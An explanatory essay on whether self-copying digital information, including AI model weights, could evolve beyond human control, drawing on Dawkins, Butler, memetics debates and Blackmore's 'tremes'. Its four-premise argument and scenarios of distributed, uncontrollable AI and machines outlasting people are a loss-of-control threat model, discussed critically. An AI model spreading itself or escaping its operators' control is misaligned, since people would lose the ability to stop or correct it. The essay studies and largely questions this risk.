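# Could self-propagating digital replicators undermine human control over technology?

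## What a replicator is, and the argument in four premises

A replicator is information that gets copied and whose properties affect how likely it is to be copied again. Genes are the standard example. Cells copy their DNA, and the effects of a gene on the organism help determine how many more copies are made. Computer files can also be replicators, including files that store an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with access to these files can copy them.

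Some evolutionary theorists and AI researchers conclude from this likeness that if machines come to copy digital information, alter it and select among the altered versions with little human influence, the world's computers would fill with whatever spreads best. They worry that people could then lose control of their technology without anyone intending it. This worry is older than the computer, but most of its current vocabulary comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*.

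### Copying, variation and success

Dawkins wanted a broader word than "gene" because he thought genes might be only one case of something more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, substantively revised 2022) gives his later definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A photocopied parking notice fits this definition. The narrower sense at the start of this section matches what Dawkins called an active replicator, one that influences its own chances of being copied.

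The word "replicator" is a little misleading, because it means the thing that is copied but sounds like the thing that does the copying. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) makes this point in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* and suggests that "replicatee" might have been better. DNA on a glass slide does nothing, and neither does a file on an unplugged disk. DNA needs the molecular machinery of a cell to copy it, much as a page needs a photocopier.

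Evolution by natural selection needs copying, variation that the copies inherit, and differences in success between the variants. Copies vary, if only through error. Space, energy and attention are limited, so some variants leave more copies than others. The survivors pass on whatever feature helped them, so that feature becomes more common with each round. After many rounds, the population contains things that look designed for spreading, although nobody designed them. Blackmore says design "must" appear once this cycle repeats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith more cautiously holds that these conditions make evolution by selection possible but do not guarantee it.

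The fitness of a variant is the number of copies it leaves that can themselves be copied. Selection is the change in a population that results when some variants have higher fitness than others.

Dawkins named three qualities that make a good replicator: fidelity, the share of copies that are exact; fecundity, the number of copies; and longevity, how long the information lasts. The information can outlast any one object that carries it. When a cell divides, for example, each daughter cell receives only half of a gene's original material, yet the sequence survives intact.

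Godfrey-Smith defends an older account of evolution in which strict replication is a special case and the requirement is heritability. Biologists measure heritability roughly as the slope of a line relating the traits of offspring to those of their parents. Exact copying gives a slope of 1 if the environment does not vary, but any slope above zero can be enough for evolution. For example, the genes behind the immune system's B-cells mutate at a very high rate, but the cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply, and their fit to it improves as the process continues. Evidence that digital systems seldom copy themselves perfectly is therefore not enough to show that they cannot evolve.

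### Vehicles, hosts and the word "selfish"

Genes help produce animals, and how those animals fare in the world affects how many copies of the genes are made. Dawkins called anything that plays the animal's role a "vehicle". The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", partly because "vehicle" suggests a passive container. Blackmore's 2010 essay *Temes* gives the example of a car. People see a car on the street, some of them buy one, and the factory builds more from the same design rather than by copying that car. The design is the replicator and the car is its vehicle. For an AI model, the weights are the replicator, and the running system that users like or dislike is the vehicle.

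A host is the person, organisation or machine whose resources go into copying the replicator. It is easy to confuse with the vehicle. In a cold, the virus's genes are the replicator, the virus particle is the vehicle, and the infected person is the host. For the AI model, the host is the company that pays for the computers, or the computers themselves. Spreading the replicator may or may not serve the host's interests.

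A replicator is selfish, in the sense used here, when its spread does not depend on benefiting its host. It may still do the host no harm, or even some good. Dawkins first applied the word "selfish" to alleles, which are alternative versions of a gene for the same place on a chromosome, so that more of one means less of another. When a biologist writes that a gene spreads "for its own sake", this means that earlier copies with a certain feature left more copies than those without it, which explains why the feature is now common. Neither that phrase nor "selfish" implies that genes have motives.

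### A worked example

In a simple example, two variants of a file differ only in how fast they multiply, and the faster one starts as 1% of the population. In each round of copying, every 100 copies of the fast variant become 110 on average, and every 100 copies of the slow one become 105.

Its share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. At the start there is 1 fast copy for every 99 slow ones. Each round multiplies that proportion by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The variants are level when

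(1.10/1.05)ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 98.8.

After about 99 rounds, then, the fast variant makes up half of the population, and after another 99 it makes up 99%. This is hard to foresee from the early rounds, because at round 50 its share is still only 9%.

Nobody in the example prefers the fast variant, and the slow one grows by 5% a round when there is room. But suppose that storage holds 10,000 files and that random deletion trims the population back to that number every round. The slow variant then falls from 9,900 copies to about 5,000 and eventually to about 100, only because the fast variant sharing the space multiplies faster.

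The calculation has no separate term for what either variant does to its host. The figures 1.10 and 1.05 already include everything that affects the rate of copying, such as usefulness, low cost, charm or being hard to delete, so harm to the host counts only to the extent that it slows copying. Copying errors also lower the rate. If one in twenty copies of the fast variant were corrupt and useless, its rate would drop to 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and a slow variant with perfect copying would keep its lead. The example also assumes that the rates stay constant and that nobody intervenes to control the replicators.

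### What "control" can mean

People who worry about losing control of technology may have three different powers in mind. The first is the power to switch off a single system or have it do as its user asks. The second is the power to decide which systems are copied. The third is the power to steer the whole population, meaning the mix of systems that will be running some years from now and what they will be like.

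An operator may be able to delete any file and still not control which variant comes to dominate the population. Suppose the operator deletes a random 8% of all copies in every round. The number of fast copies still grows, because it is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012 each round, while the number of slow copies is multiplied by 0.966 and shrinks. Every deletion succeeds, but the fast variant's share of the population rises as it did before. To keep the fast variant from growing, the operator would have to delete a little over 9% of its copies in every round for as long as the copying continued.

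Control of copying works at an earlier point. An operator who makes all the copies can decline to make more of the fast variant, and so control its rate. This is a much stronger position, but it covers only the operator's own machines. A thousand firms could each freely choose what to copy to suit their own customers, without any of them deciding the overall result.

Blackmore denies that anyone can steer the whole process of evolution. When a reader of *Temes* suggested that people would gain direct control over evolution as they merged with their technology, she replied, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." She accepted that people would affect the process, as they already affect biological evolution through genetic engineering. But she asserts her claim about control more than she argues for it. Vaccination campaigns ended the circulation of smallpox,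 which is clearly a replicator, even though the people who ran them were as much inside biological evolution as everyone else. Stopping one replicator is far from steering all of them, but it suggests that people can partly steer the process from the inside.

### Butler's letter of 1863

The English writer Samuel Butler published an early version of the argument less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor of *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler signed the letter "Cellarius", and it is reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He later developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

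Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. Watches, for example, may drive clocks to extinction. Machines are selected for their usefulness to people, as plants and animals are selected by nature, so Butler argues that people are breeding their own successors by improving their machines year after year. He expects those successors to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines will need someone to feed and repair them.

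In his letter, Butler first says that people will keep control of copying machines, then gives a reason they might hand it over. He writes that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later he allows that machines may in time develop reproductive organs of their own, since this would serve human interests and people would like nothing better than a fertile pair of steam engines.

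Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that proves impossible, he adds, human servitude has already begun. But dependence on a technology does not determine who controls it, even though being unable to abandon it easily is a real loss of freedom. People cannot give up farming, for example, and they still decide what to plant. Butler was not committed to the idea himself. In a second piece for the same newspaper in 1865, he described tools as extra limbs that people add to their bodies, rather than as a rival species.

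Butler's machines also flourish by serving people, so they are not selfish in the sense defined above. The modern argument requires only that some digital information spreads well, whether or not it serves people.

### The four premises

The modern argument is easier to test in parts. Its premises are as follows, each with what would refute it.

1. Machines can copy, vary and select digital information with little human choice. This would be false if human decisions turned out to stand behind nearly all of the copying, altering and choosing that determines which digital information lasts.
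2. The variants that spread best then prevail, whatever they do to their hosts. This would be false if copies resembled their originals too little for an advantage to carry over, or if harming a host reliably cost a variant more copies than it gained.
3. Some traits that help spreading weaken human control. This would be false if the traits that help digital systems to spread left them as easy to stop, instruct and contain as before, or made them easier.
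4. People will not, or cannot, keep control of copying. This would be false if those with the power to decide what to reproduce went on using it, even when it cost them money or an advantage over rivals.

The conclusion that people lose control of technology without anyone intending it needs all four premises. The first two imply that digital information drifts towards whatever spreads best. That drift could be harmless, or even welcome if good behaviour spread best. The premise that some traits that help information spread also weaken human control explains why the drift would be harmful. The premise about copying rules out the obvious remedy, because people who still decide what to reproduce can refuse to copy the harmful variants.

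Even Blackmore, the argument's best-known advocate, did not think in 2010 that the first premise was fully met. She used the word "teme" (now "treme") for digital information that machines copy, vary and select, but wrote that humans still did most of the varying and selecting. When a reader cited his own searches on search engines and Wikipedia as a sign of the new replicator, she replied that he was still the one wanting and choosing the information. She thought the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar searches for their own purposes.

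The fourth premise contains two claims that need different evidence. "Cannot" means that copies are already on machines that no responsible party can find or switch off. "Will not" means that people could refuse to copy a system but choose not to, because it earns them money or because a competitor would copy it anyway. Blackmore adds that a species that starts a new kind of evolution doesn't understand what it has done until it is too late to undo it. The example of the two files gives this some support, because the fast variant's share is still small at round 50. The example also shows how to avoid finding out too late, because anyone who measured the two rates in the first few rounds could have worked out the rest with simple arithmetic.

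The second premise relies most on biology, and applying the same reasoning outside biology has had mixed results. Dawkins extended it to culture by proposing the meme, his word for whatever people copy when they imitate one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have largely abandoned the memetic approach, although other evolutionary theories of culture have adopted some of its insights.

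## Ideas that spread at their carriers' expense, and the dispute over memes

Dawkins (1976) proposed the meme in *The Selfish Gene* because he wanted a second example of a replicator, and he thought human culture was full of them. He listed tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. If he was right, people have hosted replicators for as long as they have imitated one another, and the history of culture offers some evidence of what a selfish replicator can do to its hosts.

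### How a chain letter works

A typical chain letter tells its reader to send copies to ten other people, promises good luck to those who do and threatens those who don't. Blackmore's *The Power of the Meme Meme* traces this pattern to examples that readers sent to Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist with a column in *Scientific American*. The simplest was "Copy me!", which gives nobody a reason to obey. Others added a curse for refusing or three wishes for complying.

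Additions such as threats can determine whether a chain letter spreads or dies out. Suppose that 8% of readers send the ten copies requested in a plain letter. Each letter then leads to 0.8 new ones, and 100 letters dwindle to about 11 in the tenth round. If a threat raises that share to 12%, each letter leads to 1.2 new ones, and 100 letters become about 620. The writer can add a threat without having to carry it out. The letter is selfish in the sense used here because it takes up its readers' time and postage, and perhaps worries them, and it spreads whether or not they benefit.

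Chain letters are fairly harmless because they are easy to obey or throw away. Dawkins made a much more controversial claim about religion.

### Religion as a virus of the mind

Dawkins (1991) argues in *Viruses of the Mind* that parasitic information needs surroundings that copy it accurately and obey its instructions. Cells meet both needs for viruses, and computers do the same for computer viruses. He thinks human brains come close to meeting both. He rates their copying accuracy as about equal to that of an RNA virus, citing regional accents, which are stable enough for a listener to recognise but still change over time. Brains also follow many arbitrary instructions, such as to bow in a particular direction. He thinks children are especially susceptible to parasitic information because they have to absorb a language and much other information quickly, and cannot easily keep out the harmful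 part.

He then lists features of religious faith as a doctor might list symptoms. Several of them would help a belief persist once someone holds it. Someone who thinks it virtuous to believe without evidence will not give up the belief for lack of evidence, and someone who thinks mysteries are better left unsolved will not look into them. Hostility towards people who leave makes leaving harder. Dawkins expects ideas that support one another in this way to spread together, and he thinks people call such packages religions. He also points out that most believers have their parents' religion, which suggests that few of them chose it after comparing the alternatives.

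Scientific ideas can also spread quickly through a population, but Dawkins denies that they are viruses. He argues that scientists test an idea before passing it on, much as people recommend a computer program because they found it useful.

The point about parents proves less than he suggests, because how someone acquired a belief does not show whether it is true or harms them. Most people also accept that the Earth goes round the Sun because someone told them so when they were young.

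Religion may also benefit the people who carry it. In *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, Blackmore (2010) agrees with much of Dawkins's account but places belief systems on a scale from dangerous cults to beneficial traditions, with social cohesion as one benefit. Placing a religion on this scale would require measuring its effects. In another 2010 essay, Blackmore names John Bowker and Alister McGrath among the opponents who deny that God is a virus, and admits that hardly anyone has used memes to study religion empirically.

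Another problem is that the virus comparison can explain almost any doctrine after the fact. A comforting doctrine may spread because it comforts people, while Dawkins suggests that an absurd one may spread because believing it is hard, which lets believers prove their commitment. Both explanations are possible, but a useful theory would predict which kind of doctrine will spread most successfully and where. Blackmore accepts this standard and thinks memetics should be able to predict, for example, how religions that pass mainly from parent to child differ from those that recruit strangers.

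Very harmful beliefs can also destroy themselves. Dawkins's example is the Peoples Temple, which died out after its leader, Jim Jones, persuaded more than 900 followers to drink cyanide.

### Memetic drive

Blackmore thinks memes changed the human body as well as human behaviour. In her theory of memetic drive, useful skills such as lighting fires and cooking spread once human ancestors could imitate one another well. People who could not copy these skills were at a disadvantage, so genes for better imitation became more common. If imitation takes up brain space, brains would also have grown.

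Blackmore goes further than many other theories of human evolution by claiming that the fashions people happened to copy steered their genetic evolution, even when those fashions were useless for survival. If a group took to humming tunes or wearing feathers, people who were bad at copying these things would leave fewer descendants, and later generations would have brains better suited to tunes and ornament. She explains language in the same way. Sounds that people could copy accurately became common, and then people who were good at copying those sounds left more descendants. On this view, language began as a parasite and only later came to benefit its hosts.

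She contrasts this with the usual example of culture changing genes, in which dairy farming led some populations to evolve a single trait, the ability to digest milk as adults. Memetic drive would have changed digestion in many ways, following the history of recipes from cheese to hot curries, and left traces of that history in the body.

Blackmore cites two findings in support of her theory. Researchers have built simple robots and software agents that develop a shared language by imitating one another, and brain scans suggest that the parts of the human brain that grew most are involved in imitation. Both findings also fit rival theories. The robots and software agents show that imitation can produce a language, but not that human language arose this way. And if imitation was simply useful to human genes, one would expect the same brain regions to have grown.

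The feathers are also a problem for the theory, because a person who cannot follow a fashion can still have children, unless other people prefer good imitators as mates or allies. Useless fashions can shape genes only if some such preference exists, and the theory needs evidence that it does. Blackmore herself wrote that it was too early to say how the predictions of memetics would fare.

### Culture on a leash

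Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who build mathematical models of how culture changes, offer the main alternative. They argue in *Not by Genes Alone* (2004) that culture is an adaptation. In their view, the capacity for culture evolved because it helped people cope with the rapidly changing climates of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and so leave descendants.

*Memetics by another name?* (Blackmore, 2006) reviews Richerson and Boyd's book and quotes its view that "cultural variants are not replicators". A cultural variant is any idea, skill or habit that people learn from others. Richerson and Boyd reject the word "replicator" partly because people copy with so many errors and biases. They also accept the biologist E. O. Wilson's image of genes keeping culture on a leash, but add that the dog at the other end is big and clever.

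Any genetic constraint on culture would have to work through what people find easy to learn, what they enjoy and whom they choose to copy, all of which genes influence. If a culture regularly ruined the people who adopted it, those who were slow to adopt it would leave more descendants, and human psychology would gradually change. How tightly this constrains culture is an empirical question, which Rogers (1988) treated as unsettled in *Does biology constrain culture*.

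Blackmore entirely rejects the idea that genes hold culture on a leash. She accepts that the ability to imitate was an adaptation, but she thinks it had the side effect of creating new replicators, memes, whose success did not depend on helping genes. She compares memes and people to parasites and hosts, which may or may not come to coexist peacefully. She thinks culture could have wiped out early humans and may still wipe out modern ones.

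### How a costly belief can spread

Richerson and Boyd nevertheless agree with Blackmore that harmful ideas can spread. Learning from others saves people the effort of finding everything out for themselves, but they would lose that benefit if they checked every idea before accepting it. People therefore accept many ideas on trust, including some that lead them to have fewer children.

Such an idea can spread only if people learn from someone other than their parents. In an invented example, 100 adults form 50 couples. Both partners in 5 of the couples put career before family, and these couples have one child each. The other 45 couples have two each. If children learned only from their parents, 5 of the 95 children would put career first, and the view's share would fall from 10% to about 5%.

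Suppose instead that children learn only from role models, such as teachers and managers, and that career-minded adults are twice as likely as others to be role models. Career-minded adults then make up 2 in every 11 role models, so the view's share rises to about 18%. If half of the children follow their parents and half follow a role model, the share is midway between the two results, at about 12%.

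The view keeps spreading under this mixed arrangement, even though its holders have half as many children as everyone else. About 20% of adults hold it after five generations, and its share eventually levels off at 50%, where its losses within families balance its gains outside them. By then every 100 adults are raising only 75 children.

The outcome depends on *s*, the share of children who follow a role model. While the career view is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about

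0.5(1 − *s*) + 2*s* = 0.5 + 1.5*s*.

This is greater than 1 only when *s* is above one third, so the view dies out below that level. Above two thirds, it takes over the whole population.

Richerson and Boyd use this kind of mechanism to help explain why birth rates fell as societies modernised. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passages in a blog post, *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. In their account, modern economies reward people who delay having children to study and work, and others imitate these people because they have high status. The Amish and the Hutterites, two religious communities in North America, have kept large families despite considerable wealth, and Richerson and Boyd attribute this to customs that block outside influence. But these communities differ from their neighbours in many other ways. *Maladaptive ideas*, by Collins, contrasts this account with an explanation from economists,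 in which parents choose to have fewer children and invest more in each.

In these models, "harmful" means only that an idea's hosts leave fewer descendants. A professional who has no children may be happy with that outcome. The models show that an idea can spread while reducing its hosts' reproduction, but they don't show that it makes the hosts' lives worse.

The same arithmetic complicates Dawkins's case against religion. He stresses that most people get their religion from their parents, but a belief passed down this way spreads poorly if its holders have few children. On this measure at least, an inherited religion should be less harmful than an idea picked up from strangers.

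### The objections to memes

Critics of memetics often begin by questioning whether ideas can be divided into units. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that thought does not come in separate units, and that nobody can say where one meme ends and the next begins. Blackmore replies that a meme is whatever people copy, however large or small. People buy posters of single paintings, for example, but a blob of pink paint is too small for anyone to copy for its own sake, and a whole gallery is too large.

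This answers the charge that memes do not exist, but measuring them is harder. To work out a meme's fitness, a researcher must count its copies, which requires deciding what counts as a copy. The biologist David Sloan Wilson raised a related problem. Calling the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme explains nothing if the only evidence of their power is that they are common.

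Blackmore agreed and tried to test the notes with two colleagues. They gave children aged four to eight a set of keys that played the openings of four symphonies, and predicted that the children would play Beethoven's most often, even if they did not like it best. The experiment failed because every child old enough to do the task already knew the music. She cites other studies that tracked competing chemical terms and systems of musical notation, so such measurement is possible. But the anthropologist Aunger, who is sympathetic to the idea of memes, blames catch-all definitions for how little empirical work the field has produced.

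The anthropologist Dan Sperber made a more serious objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that one item can cause another very similar item without the second being a copy of the first. When one person's laugh sets off another's, for example, the second person laughs in their own way. Sperber also imagined two drawings passed along a line of people, each of whom draws what the last one drew. One is a scribble, which changes a little at every step. The other is a slightly crooked five-pointed star. People recognise it and draw the star they already know, so the later drawings are not really copies of the earlier ones.

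Dawkins saw the star as a success for memes, because recognising a shape helps people transmit it accurately. Blackmore places the cases on a continuum from laughter, where people copy nothing, to learning an unfamiliar dance. An experienced dancer picks up a new dance quickly by combining steps she already knows, but she still gets the new sequence from someone else.

Her reply works for the dance, but it does not fully answer Sperber's point. If each person corrects the star back to the standard shape, a small improvement in one drawing disappears in the next, so selection cannot accumulate improvements. The star stays the same mainly because of what people already know, and copying contributes little. Scott-Phillips, who later carried out Sperber's thought experiment, notes that both main schools of cultural evolution accept that people reconstruct what they learn. The schools disagree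 about whether a theory can safely ignore this. The objection is much weaker for a computer file, because a machine normally copies a changed file with the change intact. It applies again when a language model retells a text in its own words.

Another objection is that memes do not form lineages, or lines of descent from one copy to the next. Blackmore answers that "some do". Chain letters and printed books clearly do. But a song may borrow from dozens of others, and sometimes a person copies only a general idea. Blackmore's example of this is Sequoyah, who reputedly invented a writing system for the Cherokee language after seeing Europeans read and write. She concedes that it is probably impossible to say exactly what he copied. Her answer therefore limits memetics to the parts of culture where someone can trace the copying.

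Critics also object that cultural variation is guided. Genetic mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas a cook changes a recipe to improve it and then passes on the improved version. Blackmore replies in *Gene and Meme* that not every evolving system requires random variation. She is right that selection can act on deliberate changes, as when engineers produce several designs and customers buy one. Still, the more people foresee the results of their changes, the more their foresight explains the outcome and the less selection does. Guided variation therefore leaves people with more control over the process. Blackmore guesses that cultural variation is becoming less guided as software begins to recombine material at random.

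### Wilkins's alternative

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins wrote his first papers on memes but later lost faith in the idea. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), he responds to a magazine article in which Blackmore argued that machines were producing a third kind of replicator, after genes and memes. Wilkins thinks that Dawkins took one kind of biological inheritance, based on genes that work like a digital code, and treated it as the pattern for all evolution. Culture mostly lacks such a code. Dawkins used wearing a baseball cap backwards as an example, and Wilkins asks how many degrees of rotation count as backwards. Culture also has nothing like the fixed place on a chromosome where versions of a gene compete.

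Wilkins would replace replicators with "reproducers", a term from the philosopher James Griesemer. A reproducer is a physical thing that comes from a parent, resembles it, develops and needs suitable surroundings. In his account, culture evolves because people reproduce ideas, practices and institutions, and memes are unnecessary. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, similarly faults both sides for assuming that a Darwinian account of culture depends on whether memes count as replicators.

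Blackmore would answer that memes are poor replicators, as one might expect if they are only a few million years old. But if culture can evolve without replicators, it matters little whether poor ones count as replicators. Wilkins also accepts that machines could evolve, writing that if people make reproducers, these will evolve too. His criticism mainly changes what to look for. An AI model's weights are digital and have an exact code, but in his view the whole arrangement of weights, chips, electricity and operators would have to reproduce.

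### What the larger argument needs from memetics

The premise that the best spreaders prevail, whatever they do to their hosts, does not depend on memes. In Richerson and Boyd's models, some ideas spread despite harming their hosts, even though the models include no replicators. The models support the premise only in part, because human genetic evolution should eventually restrain the most damaging ideas. But that takes many generations, while software changes within months, so genetic evolution would offer little protection against a harmful digital variant.

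Blackmore argues more broadly that genes produced brains that became copying machinery for memes, and that memes are now producing computers that will become copying machinery for tremes. She uses memetic drive as her precedent for copying machinery that changes to suit whatever it copies. If Richerson and Boyd are right about the past, she loses that precedent, and the claim that machines will change in the same way needs evidence about machines themselves.

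## Blackmore's third replicator: information copied, varied and selected by machines

Blackmore first separated digital information from memes in 2007, when she wrote *Dangerous Memes* for a NASA book about culture in the cosmos. Until then she had used "meme" for everything that people copy, including websites, because she could find no principled way to divide artificial memes from natural ones. Thinking about other planets led her to distinguish them by whether human brains or technology did the copying. She called information copied by technology a "teme", short for "technological meme". *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* explains that she changed the spelling to "treme" in 2014 because people kept getting the old word wrong.

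### From imitating apes to computers

Blackmore starts from the idea that a replicator and the machinery that copies it evolve together. When one group of apes began to imitate sounds and skills, their bodies remained vehicles for genes but also became copying machinery for memes.

Blackmore thinks this step is happening again. People have used memes to make books, cars and computers, which she regards as vehicles for memes. A book only stores information, but a computer can also copy it. If computers also vary the information and select among the results, then these vehicles for memes have become copying machinery for a third replicator.

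This requires memes to have vehicles, and Blackmore admits that many do not. In her example, Frederick ruins a fig pudding but gives Frances the written recipe, so Frances can still make a good one. The recipe is the replicator and the pudding is its vehicle. But if Frances learns by watching Frederick cook, she may copy his mistakes, and the distinction between replicator and vehicle disappears. Blackmore expects systems that copy instructions to replace systems that copy products, because they don't pass mistakes in one product on to the next. Factories and music files already work this way.

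She also describes how machines have gradually taken over copying. Writing made memes last longer, but people still copied them by hand. Printing presses then did the copying, while people still chose what to print. By 2007 she thought machines were starting to vary and select information too. Her examples were search engines, websites that assembled essays from pieces of old ones, and programs that solved engineering problems by evolving solutions.

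The argument relies on a single precedent, which differs from the present case because programmers write the rules by which computers copy information and can rewrite them. Nobody wrote the rules by which apes imitated one another, and genes have no foresight, so nothing could have anticipated and prevented the change that imitation brought.

In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) argues that people overrate this kind of foresight. She accepts that people designed their computers and phones, but she thinks selection is the real driving force, much as it was for the human brain. Nobody designed the whole internet, as she says, but people designed most of its parts for purposes they understood, and they discard parts that fail. How much selection explains beyond this depends on who does the selecting.

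### The danger points

Blackmore calls a species that starts a new kind of evolution "Pandoran", after Pandora, whose box released the world's evils in Greek myth. She thinks such a species is in danger when it begins to imitate, and again when copying, varying and selecting start to happen outside its members' bodies.

Imitation is dangerous because the behaviours that spread may kill the imitators. For humans, Blackmore points to the energy that a large brain uses and to the risk of death in childbirth for a species that needs a narrow pelvis to walk upright. A species that survives this stage may adapt to its culture.

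Blackmore thinks the whole environment is at risk once copying moves into machines. In her worst case, the machines use up or wreck the planet's resources, and all life ends along with the tremes. In a milder one, the parent species dies but bacteria and insects survive. If the machines could already repair and reproduce themselves, they might outlast every living thing. She also allows for better outcomes, in which genes, memes and tremes coexist or people merge with their machines.

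Blackmore wrote in 2007 that overpopulation and damage to the climate were already consequences of this second danger. She counts printing and broadcasting as copying outside the body, so the danger could have begun early enough to cause these harms. But people chose what to print and broadcast, and they burned coal and cleared forests for heat, power and food. These harms are evidence that human choices can damage a planet, whether or not a third replicator exists.

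She also put the danger points into an equation, modelled on the one that the astrophysicist Frank Drake proposed in 1961 for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that could communicate with Earth:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

Here n is the number of planets in the galaxy, and fR1 is the fraction of them on which a first replicator, such as genes, survives. fR2 is the fraction of those planets on which a second replicator survives, and fR3 is the fraction of this second group on which a third does. L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator lasts. If there were 100 billion planets, fR1, fR2 and fR3 were each 1 in 100, and L were 1 in 1,000, then N would be 100.

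Those numbers are invented, and Blackmore says nobody can estimate the real ones. She suggests that new replicators may be so dangerous that few planets survive them, which would explain why people have found no sign of other civilisations. But each fraction combines the chance that a replicator appears with the chance that it lasts, so the lack of signs would be just as likely if new replicators were harmless but very rare.

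### Why a parent species might notice too late

Blackmore argues that people will not notice the third replicator in time, partly because machines take over gradually and there may be no clear moment when the change happens. She says that few people, if any, saw the significance of search engines when they first appeared. She also predicts, in *Interview with Susan Blackmore by Roy Waidler* (2014), that AI will appear in distributed systems that nobody can control, so people watching for it in a single machine may miss it.

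Blackmore also thinks tremes might be impossible to see. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014), she asks whether any information is yet copied, varied and selected without human intervention. She answers, "I do not know," and adds that "by definition" people would not know about it. They would notice only the energy and computing power it used, so she compares it to "dark information".

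But people could observe tremes even if machines did all the copying, varying and selecting, just as biologists can watch bacteria evolve without choosing which ones survive. Computers are easier to observe than bacteria in the wild, because they can keep a record of everything they do. The obstacles are practical, since nobody has time to read most stored data and companies keep much of it private. In 2010 Blackmore treated such information as something experts could measure, and asked how much storage and processing it was using.

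Her last reason is that even people who notice what is happening will carry on, because they want what the machines give them. This is a claim about whether people will use their control, so better monitoring would not refute it.

### Two definitions and three critics

Blackmore had no formal definition of a treme until the roboticist Alan Winfield asked for one in the discussion of her 2010 essay *Temes*. Blackmore offered two:

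- "information copied, varied and selected by machine"
- "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information"

Neither of Blackmore's definitions counts human beings as machines. The definitions differ mainly in the word "digital", which affected whether they covered a group of small robots in Winfield's laboratory in Bristol. The robots imitated one another's behaviour, running for only an hour and a half on their batteries. They could see and hear each other only through imperfect sensors, so the behaviour changed as it spread, and each robot selected which of the behaviours it had observed to perform. Blackmore thought the robots would meet her broader definition but not the digital one, because they copied movements and sounds.

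Both definitions imply that machines must do the copying, varying and selecting. Winfield doubted that much could meet this requirement. He argued that most internet content is ordinary human culture in digital form, such as newspapers, gossip and photos. His best candidate for something new was the index behind a search engine, which computers build for other computers to use. But Google's index would differ completely from Facebook's or Wikipedia's, so he saw no common pool of such information that could play the part culture plays for memes.

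Blackmore agreed with most of this. She wrote that things nearly always spread online because someone liked them or found them useful. She guessed that the amount of information that machines genuinely copied, varied and selected was "tiny but growing".

The biologist Hans-Cees Speel asked why technology needed a third replicator. He pointed out that laws, governments and other institutions also produce results that nobody foresaw or wanted, and that they consist of memes. Blackmore replied that people still do the varying and selecting in institutions, whereas a new kind of evolution needs a new way of copying, varying and selecting.

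Blackmore's reply justifies a separate word but does not answer Speel's point about control. If institutions can escape control even when people make every decision in them, people could lose control of technology in the same way, without any tremes. Finding a treme would therefore not be enough to show a loss of control without evidence that people control it less well than they control, say, a tax system.

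William Benzon, who writes about cultural evolution, thought that tremes would need machines with much autonomy, and he was not convinced that such machines existed. He also expected people to understand tremes fairly quickly, because they built digital technology and understand it better than biology or culture. He offered as a thought experiment a plan NASA had published in 1980 for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

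Blackmore answered that people understood tremes less well than any other part of digital technology, since no human need ever see them. The plan for the lunar factory was based on people staying in overall control. She doubted that this was still possible but did not say why. Benzon's point about autonomy was reasonable in 2010 but is weaker now that language models can pass text to one another without a person reading it.

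### From "tiny" to "a reality"

In October 2014 Blackmore still did not know whether any information met the full test. But in Adomonline's *It's too late to give machines ethics*, which appears to reprint a newspaper piece she wrote in September 2015, she asserts that all three processes are in place and that the information "must now evolve". Her main example is Google, which selects material from servers around the world. Other programs can then copy that material and pass it on.

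Nguyen-Robertson's *Memes and Tremes* reports on a talk that Blackmore gave in Melbourne in 2018. It describes copying, varying and selecting without humans as "now a reality". The examples are software at Amazon and Google that picks advertisements for each user, and two Facebook programs that developed their own language before someone switched them off.

None of these examples justifies the change. Blackmore had already cited search engines in 2007 and 2010, as signs that a third replicator was beginning to emerge. Advertisers decide which advertisements to keep paying for, largely based on what customers buy. The Facebook programs produced a new language, but people were able to stop the programs, and the language did not spread.

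### Five hard cases

The test does not require selection to be deliberate, so a program or even the weather can do it as well as a person.

| Case | Who copies | Who varies | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photocopied book | A machine, when a person asks | Authors and editors | Readers and teachers |
| A search ranking | Software that collects and stores web pages | Mostly the people who write the pages | Ranking software, then the people searching |
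| A recommendation feed | The platform's servers | Mostly the people who post | Ranking software, guided by people's reactions |
| An abandoned computer worm | The worm's code, running on infected machines | Almost nobody | The differences between machines that let it in and machines that keep it out |
| One model's text used to train another | Software that gathers the text, and the training process | The model that wrote the text | Filtering software and the developers who set it up |

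A photocopied book clearly does not qualify as a third replicator. A photocopier may smudge a page and so produce a variant, but nobody makes extra copies because of the smudge.

Blackmore's favourite example was search ranking. Ranking software orders pages partly by the links between them and by earlier searches, and she regards each page of results as a new combination of information. But people made most of those links and searches, so the software is largely adding up human choices. A page of results also usually disappears after someone reads it, leaving no copies.

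Ilya Nosyrev, who commented on Blackmore's essay, suggested a better example. Some documents rank highly because their keywords and structure match what the software treats as relevant, even if the text is rubbish. A program could write 1,000 such pages, keep the 10 that rank highest, write 100 variants of each, and repeat the process. The pages would meet Blackmore's definition of tremes, because machines would do the copying, varying and selecting while a person only collected the advertising money. But the owner could switch the program off at any time, so tremes can remain under human control.

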